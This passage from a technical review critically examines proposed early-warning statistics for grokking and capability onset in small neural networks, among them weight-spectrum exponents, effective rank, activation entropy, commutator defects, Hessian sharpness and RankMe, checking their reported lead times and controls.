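| MNIST: mean α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| MNIST: correlation traps, first and second layer | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 7.5 and 1 |
| Modular addition: test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Modular addition: mean α | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Modular addition: mean traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

On MNIST, α fell below 2 during overfitting, as the theory predicts, but it gave little or no warning. At peak accuracy, α was still 3.6 in the first layer and 2.3 in the second. In 2025, Prakash and Martin wrote that the fall below 2 "directly precedes and coincides with" the loss of accuracy. By 2026, they had placed the fall in α just after the loss of accuracy and demoted α to a secondary signal, though they still described it as an early warning. Neither paper reports a lead time, so the MNIST evidence suggests that α falls below 2 with or after the loss of accuracy.

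Prakash and Martin's main signal is now the correlation trap, an outlying eigenvalue that remains after one shuffles a matrix's entries. A single oversized weight can cause one. In the collapsed MNIST network, one first-layer weight reached about −14.8. Since the layer is 784 × 200, this entry alone guarantees an eigenvalue of at least 14.8²/784, or 0.28, after any shuffle. The random baseline for that shape ends at about 2.27σ², so the eigenvalue lies outside it whenever the weights' standard deviation σ is below 0.35. The traps also seem to be connected to the network's failure. When Prakash and Martin drew the layer's top singular vector as an image, it resembled a figure 8, which they interpret as memorization of a prototype from the training set.

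The traps appeared around the time accuracy began to fall. One spectrum from just before the collapse already contains a trap, so traps might give a short warning. However, a run with a small amount of weight decay also developed traps, two in the first layer and one in the second, although its test accuracy dipped only slightly and then stayed near its peak. An alarm triggered by the first trap would have gone off in both runs. An alarm based on the number of traps might separate them, but researchers would have to choose the threshold before looking at new runs.

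Prakash and Martin compared their two signals with four other measures, none of which clearly identified the collapse:

- Activation sparsity, the share of inactive neurons, rose during grokking and kept rising during the collapse. It bent slightly near peak accuracy, but it did the same in the run with weight decay.
- Circuit complexity, which measures how much the outputs change after deleting a tenth of the weights, stayed low and nearly flat until some noise at the end.
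- The entropy of the absolute weights fell sharply during the collapse, but earlier work had proposed such a fall as a sign of generalization.
- The total weight norm kept growing throughout the run.

The comparison somewhat favours α, because the theory gives a limit of 2 for α and no limit for the others. In a second MNIST experiment with smaller initial weights, the norm averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during it and 27.6 during the collapse. A monitor with a suitable threshold could also have detected that rise, but the norm grows without weight decay, so it might have risen even if accuracy had held.

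The modular addition results are a serious problem for using 2 as the lower limit for α. At peak accuracy, four of the transformer's eight matrices had an α below 2, which should indicate overfitting, but none did after the collapse. A warning based on this limit would therefore have flagged the network at its peak and missed the collapse. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that α is distorted in this model, where the tail is hard to fit, and they advise inspecting the spectra by eye. They interpret the later rise in α as a sign of forgetting. But if both a fall below 2 and a rise above it can mark the same kind of collapse, α alone can't identify one in a new model.

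Martin develops WeightWatcher, so a test by independent researchers, with thresholds fixed in advance, would be more convincing. Prakash and Martin also apply their interpretation to large models. They found an unusual number of layers with α below 2 in OpenAI's open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and suggest that this may hurt performance unpredictably. But they didn't test how those models behave, and their own transformer scored 97 percent with α below 2 in half of its matrices.

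### Effective rank keeps falling after grokking

Yunis and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network's weights become low-rank at the same time as it groks. If so, effective rank would signal grokking as it happens. Truong checked the timing by training small networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, continuing long after they had generalized.

In each run, Truong held the total size of the weights fixed at a chosen multiple of a reference value, with six random seeds per setting. A network counted as having grokked when it reached 90 percent test accuracy. Compression of the embedding counted as finished when its effective rank, in the squared form, had completed 90 percent of its fall from the value at grokking to the final value. Compression finished a median of 18,000 steps after grokking for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, roughly as long as the networks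 had taken to grok. If the threshold for compression is 80 percent of the fall, the gap shrinks to about 11,000 steps, and at 95 percent it grows to about 25,000.

Effective rank measured at the transition can therefore be badly misleading, because networks with similar ranks at that point can differ widely later. In two neighbouring settings, the effective rank at grokking was 46 and 48. By the end of training, the first had fallen only to 42, while the second had fallen to 12. The first network also never generalized completely, with test accuracy levelling off near 99 percent.

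This lag concerns the end of the compression, but an alarm could respond to the beginning. Its usefulness depends on how much of the total fall has already happened when the network groks. Truong found that this share was 0.87 in a transformer without normalization. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales the numbers passing through the network to a standard mean and spread, and changing nothing else reduced the share to 0.25. In a plain network without attention, it was 0.66.

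Suppose the effective rank falls from 50 to 10 during training, and an alarm goes off when it has halved to 25. In the architecture where 0.87 of the drop happens before the transition, the rank is about 15 at the transition, so the alarm has already gone off. In the architecture where the share is 0.25, the rank is still 40 at the transition, so the alarm goes off only after the network has generalized.

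The exact shares are uncertain because this experiment used few seeds and stopped at 60,000 steps. Truong presents the direction of the effect as the finding. Its cause is also unknown. LayerNorm may make the network insensitive to the size of its inputs, which would let it answer correctly before the embedding has compressed. In a test planned in advance, Truong added only a rescaling of the embedding's output. The share was 0.90, almost the same as without normalization, so this explanation failed. Without a better explanation, a monitor based on rank would have to be calibrated separately for each architecture.

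Truong also ran a larger set of transformers without normalization until most had settled. Their median lag was about 27,000 steps, even though such networks do most of their compressing before they grok. Both results can hold if the last part of the compression is slow. Grokking times in these runs varied widely, from about 1,000 steps to more than 100,000 with the same setting. Only 16 of the 21 runs with a fixed weight norm reached 90 percent test accuracy.

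Rank can also fall when no transition is coming. In a plain network with little weight decay, the embedding had an effective rank of about 22 at grokking and stayed there for a while. Much later, the weight norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4. The network had already generalized by then, so treating this later drop as a precursor would have produced a false alarm.

Truong's main lag figures are for the embedding only, whereas Yunis and colleagues looked at all the weight matrices, so none of this fully refutes their findings. The choice of matrix seems to matter a good deal. AlQuabeh and colleagues reported in 2025 that the embedding's rank stayed largely stable while the next layer's fell, and Truong does not resolve that disagreement.

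In an early version of Truong's addition experiment, with only a handful of settings, the size of the weights had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the time at which compression finished. With nine settings, the correlation was 0.29. Correlations from so few settings can be misleading, and many claims about early signals rest on samples no larger than the first one.

### Spectral entropy of the activations

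The best evidence for a rank-like precursor comes from activations instead of weights. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tracked the last hidden layer of a one-layer transformer as it learned addition modulo 97. Every 200 steps, they computed the covariance matrix of the activations on 512 training examples, took the entropy of its normalized eigenvalues, and divided it by the largest possible entropy. The result is 1 if the activations spread evenly over all directions and 0 if they lie along a single one.

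This entropy is the squared form of RankMe on a logarithmic scale. With 128 dimensions, the typical starting entropy of 0.78 corresponds to an effective rank of 44, and the researchers' proposed critical threshold of 0.609 corresponds to an effective rank of 19.

Truong and colleagues' detection rule required the entropy to fall by more than 0.05 within five measurements. This happened before grokking in all 10 runs, with a mean lead of 1,020 steps, and grokking came at step 14,360 on average. Part of the lead may come from defining grokking as 99 percent test accuracy, since accuracy could already be climbing when the rule is met. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, the rule was met before grokking in only 5 of 10 runs. They point out that those networks grokked quickly, which left little time for a rule that needs 1,000 steps of measurements.

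The threshold of 0.609 is less convincing than the fall itself. It is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. In a run that groks at 0.654 after a steady decline, the entropy hasn't yet crossed the threshold, so the researchers can't be right that the crossing precedes grokking in every run. Their intervention also casts doubt on the threshold. They kept the entropy above it by blending each example's activations with a little of another's. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average, but all 10 networks still grokked.

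Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts the distance from the threshold into the number of steps remaining. Its main reported error, about 4 percent, applies to forecasts made one step before grokking, which is too late to be useful. For an individual run, the 95 percent range is about 6,000 steps either way. The entropy beat six other predictors, including the weight norm and the speed at which the entropy falls, but the researchers did not test the step number, which is an obvious predictor to include. The number of steps remaining drops by one with every step, so a forecast that assumes each run will grok when the average run did might perform quite well.

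They also report a false alarm in a plain network without attention. The entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. They suggest that such networks lack the right structure to learn the general solution. But Truong's plain networks did grok modular addition, with a different modulus and training set-up, so the architecture can't be the whole reason. The network may have needed other settings or more time.

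### The spectrum of successive weight updates

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, analyzes changes in the weights rather than the weights themselves. Xu takes 20 consecutive updates of a small transformer's attention weights, computes the dot product of every pair, and finds the eigenvalues of the resulting 20 × 20 matrix. The number of large eigenvalues indicates how many independent directions the updates span, so only one is large if all the updates point the same way. Xu tracks the gap between the second and third eigenvalues, which closes as the second direction weakens to the level of the third.

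The gap depends on the size of the updates as well as their directions. Halving every update divides each eigenvalue, and therefore the gap, by four. Shrinking the updates to about a sixth of their size is enough to reduce the gap 40-fold. Dividing the gap by the sum of the eigenvalues would remove this effect.

Xu trained networks on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, with and without weight decay, using three seeds each. Four of the operations grokked with weight decay, and the other two never did.

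| Operations | Weight decay | Grokked | Runs in which the gap fell sharply | Mean fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that can grok | 1.0 | yes | 12 of 12 | 40-fold |
| The same four | none | no | 0 of 12 | 1.2-fold |
| Two that never grokked | 1.0 | no | 1 of 6 | 1.5-fold |
| The same two | none | no | 0 of 6 | 1.1-fold |

Across all 24 control runs, the gap gave one false alarm, a rate of 4 percent. But 18 of those controls had no weight decay, while every run that grokked had it. Weight decay directly changes the updates, since at Xu's settings it pulls every weight 0.1 percent of the way to zero at each step. A difference between runs with and without it could therefore come from weight decay itself rather than from the approach of generalization.

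Only six controls had the same weight decay as the grokking runs, and the one false alarm was among them. The false alarm rate for these six is 17 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to 64 percent. Weight decay alone doesn't close the gap, since five of the six showed no comparable fall. But all six learned different operations from the grokking runs, so no control matches those runs in both operation and weight decay. A better control would match both, and would use either too little training data to generalize or random labels. Random labels are a demanding test, and the measure in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* failed it.

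Weight decay and grokking are even harder to separate in a companion paper, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), which reports on 48 runs across several tasks. All 24 runs with weight decay grokked, and only 1 of the 24 without it did. The weight decay setting alone would therefore have predicted the outcome correctly in 47 of the 48 runs before training began. To be useful, the gap would have to improve on that prediction, which it could do in only one run. The gap also declined in the controls without weight decay on the synthetic language tasks Dyck and SCAN, though more gradually.

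Xu's two papers also describe the exception differently. In the first, the exception is a run with weight decay on an operation that never grokked, where the gap fell at step 41,700. In the second, it is a run without weight decay that grokked late. The first run would be a false alarm and the second a correct detection. With so few matched controls, one run greatly changes the false positive rate.

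Some evidence suggests that the leading update directions are meaningful. Xu took networks that had grokked, nudged their weights along these directions, and recorded which inputs were most affected. For addition, the effect varied in a wave-like pattern with the sum of the two numbers. Up to 40 percent of its power was at a single frequency, compared with 2 percent if the power were spread evenly. Earlier research had found that networks use such waves to solve modular addition. For subtraction, however, the effects of the leading directions were no more concentrated than those of the directions below the gap.

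The timing is less clear than the separation between runs. In 12 networks that grokked, Xu found that the gap was 15 to 110 times smaller when test accuracy passed 95 percent than it had been early in training. The gap in the attention matrices' own spectra was 4 to 8 times smaller. These comparisons show that the gaps had narrowed by the time of grokking, but not when they would have crossed a fixed alarm threshold, and neither paper gives lead times. In a small language model trained on children's stories, changes in the loss came about five measurement windows before the related changes in the spectrum, which is the reverse of the order needed for early warning. In GPT-2, the loss and the spectrum changed together.

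It is also unclear which gap to watch. In the language models, Xu mostly uses the one that correlates best with the validation loss, which can't be identified until the run is over. The key gap also depends on the optimizer. On the same children's-story model, it came after the second eigenvalue with AdamW and after the first with Muon.

Random matrix theory gives a threshold above which noise cannot explain an eigenvalue. Xu tested whether crossing this threshold could serve as a warning in the two language models, using windows of ten updates. Every singular value was at least 8 times the threshold, and the median ratio for the smallest one was above 50, so there was no crossing to detect. Xu concludes that all ten directions are signal and that the important structure lies in the gaps between their singular values.

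The comparison doesn't establish the first conclusion, though the second may be right. The detection threshold applies to the strength of an added direction, not to the observed singular value. In the square matrices described earlier, the threshold was a strength of 1, yet pure noise produced singular values of up to 2. The mismatch is far greater for ten updates with more than 160 million numbers each. Pure noise with standard deviation ν in p dimensions has singular values of about ν√p, while the threshold for ten updates is ν(9p)^(1/4). The noise values are therefore about 65 times the threshold, slightly above the largest ratio that Xu measured, 63. Random updates would have passed the test just as easily, so passing it can't serve as a warning.

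## Grokking experiments that track curvature

The weight statistics in those experiments mostly changed together with grokking or after it. The commutator defect, which measures how much the final weights depend on the order of two gradient steps, looks more promising as an early signal. In Xu's experiments, it rose before grokking on three kinds of task, in some runs more than 100,000 steps before.

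### Three kinds of task

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) began with the six arithmetic operations from the experiments on weight updates. The networks grokked only four of them. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu added two tasks, SCAN and Dyck-1. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck-1, it reads a row of 24 brackets and gives the nesting depth at each one. For the shorter row (()()), the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0.

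| | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Training examples | 4,704 | 2,048 | 50 |
| Learning rates | 0.00003 to 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.00003 to 0.01 |
| Runs | 108 | 13 | 16 |
| Runs that grokked | up to 72 | 12 | 15 |
| Runs with a usable lead time | 43 | 11 | 15 |

All of these runs used strong weight decay. The alarm triggers at the first measurement where the defect is above 20 and more than ten times its baseline, which is the median of the run's first three measurements. On modular arithmetic at a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before 90 percent test accuracy in all 12 runs. The lead ranged from 800 to 112,000 steps on SCAN and from 200 to 65,000 steps on Dyck-1.

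Xu's count of 11 successes out of 11 on SCAN leaves out two runs. One grokked at step 2,500 without an alarm, so the alarm preceded grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. The other never grokked, and Xu doesn't report how its defect changed. One Dyck-1 run also never grokked. The table of individual runs shows an alarm before grokking in all 15 other Dyck-1 runs, although parts of the text and the fit described below include only 14.

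The gap is larger on modular arithmetic. The sweep covered four operations, six learning rates and three seeds, making 72 runs that should have grokked, but only 43 had an onset Xu could use. At the highest learning rates, networks grokked within 1,000 steps and the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60, close to the minimum for an alarm. Xu describes the two events as concurrent at these rates. The 12 of 12 result holds at one learning rate. Over the whole sweep, the alarm may have given a usable warning in only about 60 percent of the grokking runs.

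### How much of the lead comes from the definitions

For SCAN and Dyck-1, Xu dates grokking to when test accuracy has stayed at or above 98 percent for three evaluations. A separate analysis of six of the same runs uses the first time accuracy reaches 95 percent. The alarms come at the same steps in both analyses, but the lead times before grokking are very different.

| Task | Mean lead to 95 percent, first crossing | Mean lead to 98 percent, sustained |
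|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 800 steps | 4,733 steps |
| SCAN | 2,033 steps | 5,767 steps |

On Dyck-1, more than four fifths of the longer lead comes after the network has reached 95 percent accuracy, by which point testing the model would have shown the new skill.

In one extreme case, a Dyck-1 run at the highest learning rate, test accuracy first passed 98 percent at step 900, then repeatedly fell and recovered until it settled at step 11,900. The alarm also came at step 900, so its lead is zero steps if measured to the first crossing and 11,000 if measured to the point where accuracy settled. Xu reasonably requires sustained accuracy, because a single crossing can be a fluke. But a safety monitor should warn before a capability first appears, and in this run the alarm came at the same step.

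The alarm also comes suspiciously early in some runs. In all three Dyck-1 runs at a learning rate of 0.001, it went off at step 200. Xu measured the defect at most once every 100 steps, so this was no later than the third measurement and fell inside the baseline period. The defect was therefore already rising during the measurements used to define its normal level.

### A scaling law that a clock can reproduce

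Xu fitted the lead time Δt to the grokking time t with a power law, Δt = C·t^α. The exponent α was 1.27 on modular arithmetic, 1.18 on SCAN and 1.13 on Dyck-1. Xu concludes that the lead time grows faster than the grokking time, which would make the defect most useful in slow, expensive runs.

However, the lead is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so the two sides of the fit aren't independent. If an alarm always comes early, the lead is nearly equal to the grokking time, and the exponent has to be close to 1, though it can easily be above 1. For example, an alarm that goes off at step 1,000 of every run, whatever the network is doing, has a lead of 1,000 steps if the network groks at step 2,000 and 19,000 steps if it groks at step 20,000. The grokking time grows 10-fold and the lead 19-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.28.

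The same clock performs about as well as the defect on Xu's data. In the 11 SCAN runs used for the fit, its median lead is 6,200 steps, the same as the defect's. A power law fitted to the clock's leads has an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985, compared with 1.18 and 0.990 for the defect. The clock also gives an alarm in time in the run where the defect gave none. The defect may still contain information about grokking, but the scaling law is not evidence that it does.

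One also can't extrapolate the law. For SCAN, it is Δt = 0.149·t^1.18, where t is the grokking step and Δt is the lead. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, this gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, so the warning would have had to come before training began. The same is true of any SCAN run that groks after about step 39,000. The law for Dyck-1 has this problem too, giving a lead of about 70,600 steps for a run that grokked at step 68,000.

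The individual runs don't support the suggestion in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that the law gives a predictable window for grokking once the defect spikes. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate both had an alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. The three Dyck-1 runs at a learning rate of 0.001 all had an alarm at step 200, but grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

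### Alarms in networks that never generalize

The most important limitation of the modular arithmetic study, which Xu states in the abstract, is that a rise in the defect doesn't show which runs will generalize. The defect rose to 30 to 50 times its baseline even on the two operations that the networks never learned, well past the tenfold increase in the alarm rule. It also rose at a comparable rate on the four learnable operations when Xu trained without weight decay and the networks didn't generalize. Xu therefore calls a rise in the defect necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

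In the runs that grokked, the defect eventually reached at least 513 times its baseline, while the largest rise on the two unlearned operations was 47-fold. A threshold of 100 times baseline would separate these groups. But the curves overlap early in training, so a higher threshold would also delay the alarm, and Xu doesn't report how much lead time would remain.

None of Xu's six control runs without weight decay on SCAN and Dyck-1 grokked. Xu reports this as no false positives but doesn't say whether the alarm went off in any of those runs, so the false positive rate on the two tasks is unknown.

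The rises without grokking may occur because gradients shrink after memorization, which can raise the defect without any increase in curvature. Xu's procedure corrects for gradients too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic. If shrinking gradients are the main cause, the alarm mostly detects the end of memorization, which comes before grokking by definition but also happens in networks that never generalize.

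### Signals that changed order between tasks

Xu also tracked how concentrated the path of the weights was, measured as the share of variation in the checkpoints' changes from the initial weights that lies along a single direction. On one Dyck-1 run this share peaked at step 600 and then fell from about 87 to 52 percent, 2,300 steps before sustained grokking. On SCAN it kept rising through grokking and beyond. Xu concludes that a fall in concentration isn't a universal precursor of grokking. The evidence that it precedes grokking is weak even on Dyck-1, because that network first reached 95 percent accuracy at step 600, when the share peaked.

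A proposed explanation for the defect had a similar problem. When two singular values are nearly equal, their singular directions are free to rotate, which could make the order of gradient steps matter more. On modular arithmetic, the two largest singular values of an attention matrix became nearly equal before the defect rose and separated before grokking. But on SCAN and Dyck-1, they were nearly equal from the start and stayed that way in the controls. In the runs that grokked, they separated only after the networks had generalized.

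### Trying to speed up or delay grokking

If the defect helps cause grokking, changing it should change when grokking happens. Xu tested this on modular arithmetic by pushing the weights every 50 steps along the direction that separates the results of taking gradient steps in the two orders. The pushes were up to 500 times the size of a gradient step, but all 27 runs grokked at about the usual time.

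Xu also tried to suppress the effect by weakening the part of each gradient that lay outside the 16 directions along which the weights had mainly moved in an earlier run. Removing 75 percent of this part delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in each of 12 runs. Confining the network to 16 random directions also prevented grokking, which is unsurprising because the network has 290,000 weights.

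At intermediate strengths, random directions made almost no difference, and Xu takes this as evidence that the learned directions matter. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the random control would have had little effect whatever the role of the learned directions. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so the procedure shrinks nearly the whole gradient by a constant factor. The optimizer, AdamW, then cancels most of that shrinkage by dividing each weight's gradient by its recent typical size.

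On the other two tasks, some of the interventions that were meant to raise the defect did speed up grokking.

| Intervention | SCAN: grokking step | Dyck-1: grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 to 17,500 | about 2,900 |
| Noise at right angles to the gradient | about 8,500 | about 40 percent earlier |
| One large push along the commutator direction | never | about 1,500 |
| Removing the gradient outside the learned directions | about 28,500 | about 4,500 |
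| Penalizing that part of the gradient | never | delayed |

"Never" here means not within the training budget. Xu reports that noise made SCAN networks grok 32 percent sooner than the fastest untreated one, but the treated network grokked at step 8,500 and the fastest untreated one at step 9,500, a reduction of only 11 percent. A 32 percent reduction would fit a baseline of about 12,500 steps, perhaps an average over seeds. In the main experiment, untreated networks with the same learning rate grokked at steps 6,500 to 7,200, earlier than the treated SCAN network. The SCAN speedup is therefore well within the variation between untreated runs.

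The halving on Dyck-1 is more impressive, though untreated seeds there ranged from 2,900 to 7,500 steps. All of these interventions change more than the defect. Noise and large pushes also move the weights, and restricting the gradient limits everything the network can learn. The experiments show that grokking requires the weights to be free to move in many directions, but not that a rising defect causes grokking.

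### Hessian eigenvalues during grokking

Studies that track the Hessian through grokking find that it changes together with generalization. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, with three seeds. They tracked relative flatness, a trace of the final layer's Hessian weighted by the size of that layer's weights. Despite the name, a low value means a flat solution. The value stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply only when the network began to generalize, so it would have given no earlier warning than testing the model.

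Tuci and colleagues reached the same conclusion with small networks that learned addition modulo 97. They computed the trace, the sharpness and the wider Hessian spectrum at 100 checkpoints, spaced 200 passes over the data apart, and found that the spectrum changed as the networks grokked. With that spacing, they could have missed a change that came less than 200 passes before grokking. In one three-layer network, the trace and the sharpness fell throughout training, while the researchers' sharpness dimension dropped abruptly at the transition.

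*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) links grokking to a larger condition number of the Hessian, which slows gradient descent. To predict grokking early in training, it proposes monitoring the training loss rather than the Hessian.

Researchers disagree about whether grokking should make the loss flatter or sharper. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations of five objects and stopped when about half the networks had generalized. Sharpness and validation accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.80, which suggested that networks grok only in flat regions. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) argues that generalizing solutions are sharper than memorizing ones. In its account, the general solution to modular addition depends on waves that must line up precisely, so small changes to the weights ruin it, while there are many ways to memorize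 the addition table.

The most direct test supports neither a simple link between flatness and grokking nor the use of sharpness as an early warning. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which pushes training towards flat regions. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The table gives averages for a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113.

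| Training method | Runs that grokked | Final validation accuracy | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 |
| SAM alone, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 42% | 0.000013 |
| Weight decay alone | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 |
| Weight decay and SAM, ρ = 1 | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 1.27 |

The flattest networks had only memorized the training data, while the sharpest had generalized. Across all settings, none of the 180 runs with SAM alone grokked, compared with 99 percent of the 200 runs with weight decay. Adding SAM to weight decay made grokking happen up to four times sooner, measured in passes over the data, but each SAM step needs two gradients instead of one.

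Part of the difference in sharpness could come from weight decay, since smaller weights can raise sharpness without changing what a network computes. Harwani also reports sharpness divided by the squared size of the weights, but this exaggerates the effect of weight size, whereas multiplying would correct for it. A rough recalculation from the published averages leaves the order in the table unchanged. Harwani measured the Hessian only at the end of each run, so these results don't show when sharpness changed.

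Harwani's results conflict with the claim by Han and colleagues that flatness may be necessary for generalization. When they penalized flat solutions in an image classifier, its validation accuracy stayed near 60 percent, compared with about 78 percent at best, and it rose sharply once they removed the penalty. But Harwani found networks that generalized with relative flatness values above 1,000, while unregularized networks that only memorized averaged 48. Relative flatness also depends on how confident a network is. If the probability it assigns to the right answer rises from 99 to 99.9 percent and nothing else changes, relative flatness falls about tenfold, even though the network gives the same answers.

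Harwani also constructs a case in which a network that memorizes and one that generalizes have the same Hessian trace. The inputs are lists of ten numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. One network memorizes 100 examples with a separate neuron for each. The other has four neurons, one for each combination of the first two inputs, and is right on every possible list. In both, exactly one neuron responds to each training example, and with suitably scaled weights the trace of the Hessian is 12. The squared norm of the weights is 9,200 in the first network and 16 in the second. The network that generalizes is sharper, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of at least 1, compared with 0.12 for the network that memorizes.

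## Five statistics compared on models learning many skills

Most of the grokking experiments follow networks that learn a single skill, and most papers test only one or two statistics. Language models learn many skills at once, and a monitor has to use whichever statistic changes first. In February 2026, Billa compared five statistics on small transformers learning eight tasks together.

### The models and tasks

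Billa trained models of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million weights. Each learned to copy, reverse and sort rows of symbols, compare two numbers, judge whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s (parity), add, multiply, and find remainders (modular arithmetic). Every task had three levels of difficulty, with multiplication going from one digit by one digit to two by two. A program kept generating fresh examples, so the models, unlike those in grokking experiments, had no fixed training set to memorize.

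This design gives 120 possible onsets. Billa estimates that only about 40 are independent, because the levels of a task are related and models of neighbouring size behave alike. In the revised version of the study, which supplies the figures below unless otherwise noted, an onset requires at least 50 percent accuracy at three checkpoints in a row. By this rule, 119 of the 120 onsets occurred, and the missing one was for two-digit multiplication, which the smallest model never learned.

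Billa classifies addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic as hard and the other five tasks as easy. At the top level, the models learned all the easy tasks by step 2,200 and none of the hard ones before step 5,700.

The 50 percent rule works badly for two of the easy tasks. On parity, a model that always answers "odd" is right about half the time. On comparison, always answering "less" is right about 45 percent of the time for one-digit numbers, where one pair in ten is a tie, and almost 50 percent for longer numbers. This probably explains why all five models reached the threshold later on one-digit comparison than on two- or three-digit comparison. Some onsets on the easy tasks may therefore show only that a model has learned which words count as answers.

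### How often each statistic led

| Statistic | What it measures | Share of cases in which it led behaviour | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | directions used by the activations on one task | 86%, later revised to 71% | about 1 second |
| Fisher effective rank | variety among the gradients of single examples | about 62% | about 85 seconds |
| Gradient covariance rank | variety among the gradients of batches | about 50% | about 15 seconds |
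| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | sharpness of the loss over all tasks | 17% | about 30 seconds |
| LLC | complexity of the loss surface | 0 of 24 | about 11 seconds |

Billa gives these rates for the smallest model. The Hessian figure may not come from that model, since an appendix bases it on two public language models and the list of computing resources used includes no Hessian runs on the small models. The revised RankMe rate, 5 of 7 onsets at the top level, also depends on the definition of onset. If accuracy has to hold for five checkpoints instead of three, the rate returns to 86 percent, and with ten it reaches 100 percent, because a later onset leaves more time for the rank to change.

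The timings also come from the smallest model. For language models with 160 and 410 million weights, Billa's totals average about a minute and a half per checkpoint for RankMe and nearly eight minutes for the Hessian. RankMe took about 14 minutes for one checkpoint of a 2.8-billion-weight model. These all ran on a single consumer graphics card, so RankMe is practical to run.

RankMe is computed from a model's activations, not its weights. Billa ran 200 examples of a task through the model, collected the final layer's activations, and computed their effective rank. The measure comes from *RankMe* (2022), which used it to evaluate fully trained image models without labelled data. In Billa's version, someone has to name the skill and supply examples of it before monitoring starts, as with an ordinary test. The comparison does not show that any statistic of the weights alone changes before the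 model's behaviour does.

### A drop that came before almost everything

RankMe fell sharply for every task in every model during the first 200 to 1,000 steps, then recovered. Its lowest value averaged 2.1 for modular arithmetic, 3.9 for addition and 5.3 for multiplication. For addition, it climbed back to between 8 and 12 before the models could do the task.

RankMe's fall and recovery came before the onset of every hard task at all five model sizes. This order is expected, because the fall and recovery happens in the first thousand steps of every run, while the hard tasks take at least 5,700 steps to learn. In the three larger models, it came before the onsets of the three hard tasks but none of the easy ones. Using step 500 as the signal in every run does better. The table counts the top-level onsets that came after RankMe's fall and recovery, and those that came after step 500.

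| Model | Preceded by RankMe | Preceded by a clock set to step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 weights | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 1.8 million | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 7.4 million | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 25 million | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 85 million | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Step 500 was chosen with the onsets already known, but the comparison shows that these lead rates mean little without runs in which the skill never appears. Billa's design has only one such case, two-digit multiplication in the smallest model, and the rank for multiplication collapsed there too.

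The average log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer provided a simpler early warning on the same tasks. It passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50 percent, depending on the task. Dating onsets by log-probability would therefore shorten RankMe's lead, although Billa concludes that it would lengthen it. For example, if the rank changes at step 1,000, log-probability passes its midpoint at step 1,500 and accuracy passes 50 percent at step 20,000, then RankMe leads accuracy by 19,000 steps but log-probability by only 500.

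Some evidence suggests that the change in rank is related to the tasks. Billa trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct next symbol from the activations. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy on addition rose by 18 percentage points before the model could add. For modular arithmetic, however, the probe didn't improve in two of the five models, although RankMe still counted as a leading indicator there. On the comparison task, the probe scored 96 percent in an untrained model, so a high score alone doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

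Billa also tested for causation by freezing one layer during the first 1,000 steps. In the smallest model, which has two layers, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the input layer made it appear earlier, at step 11,500. In a six-layer model, freezing either the first or the last layer made addition appear earlier. Billa calls the result suggestive. With only two layers, we can't tell whether the output layer itself matters or whether the effect comes from freezing half the network.

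### Whether the comparison was fair

Billa's main method tests whether a statistic changes before the model's performance does. It computes the change in each from one checkpoint to the next, then shifts one series of changes against the other by up to 20 checkpoints in either direction to find where they correlate most strongly. The statistic counts as a precursor if its changes come first at that shift and the correlation there exceeds 0.3 in absolute value.

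A live monitor can't do this matching, because the best match depends on the rise in performance, which hasn't happened yet when a warning would be useful. The matching also measures leads in checkpoints rather than steps. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps at first, every 500 after step 10,000 and every 2,000 after step 50,000, so a lead of five checkpoints could mean 500 steps or 10,000.

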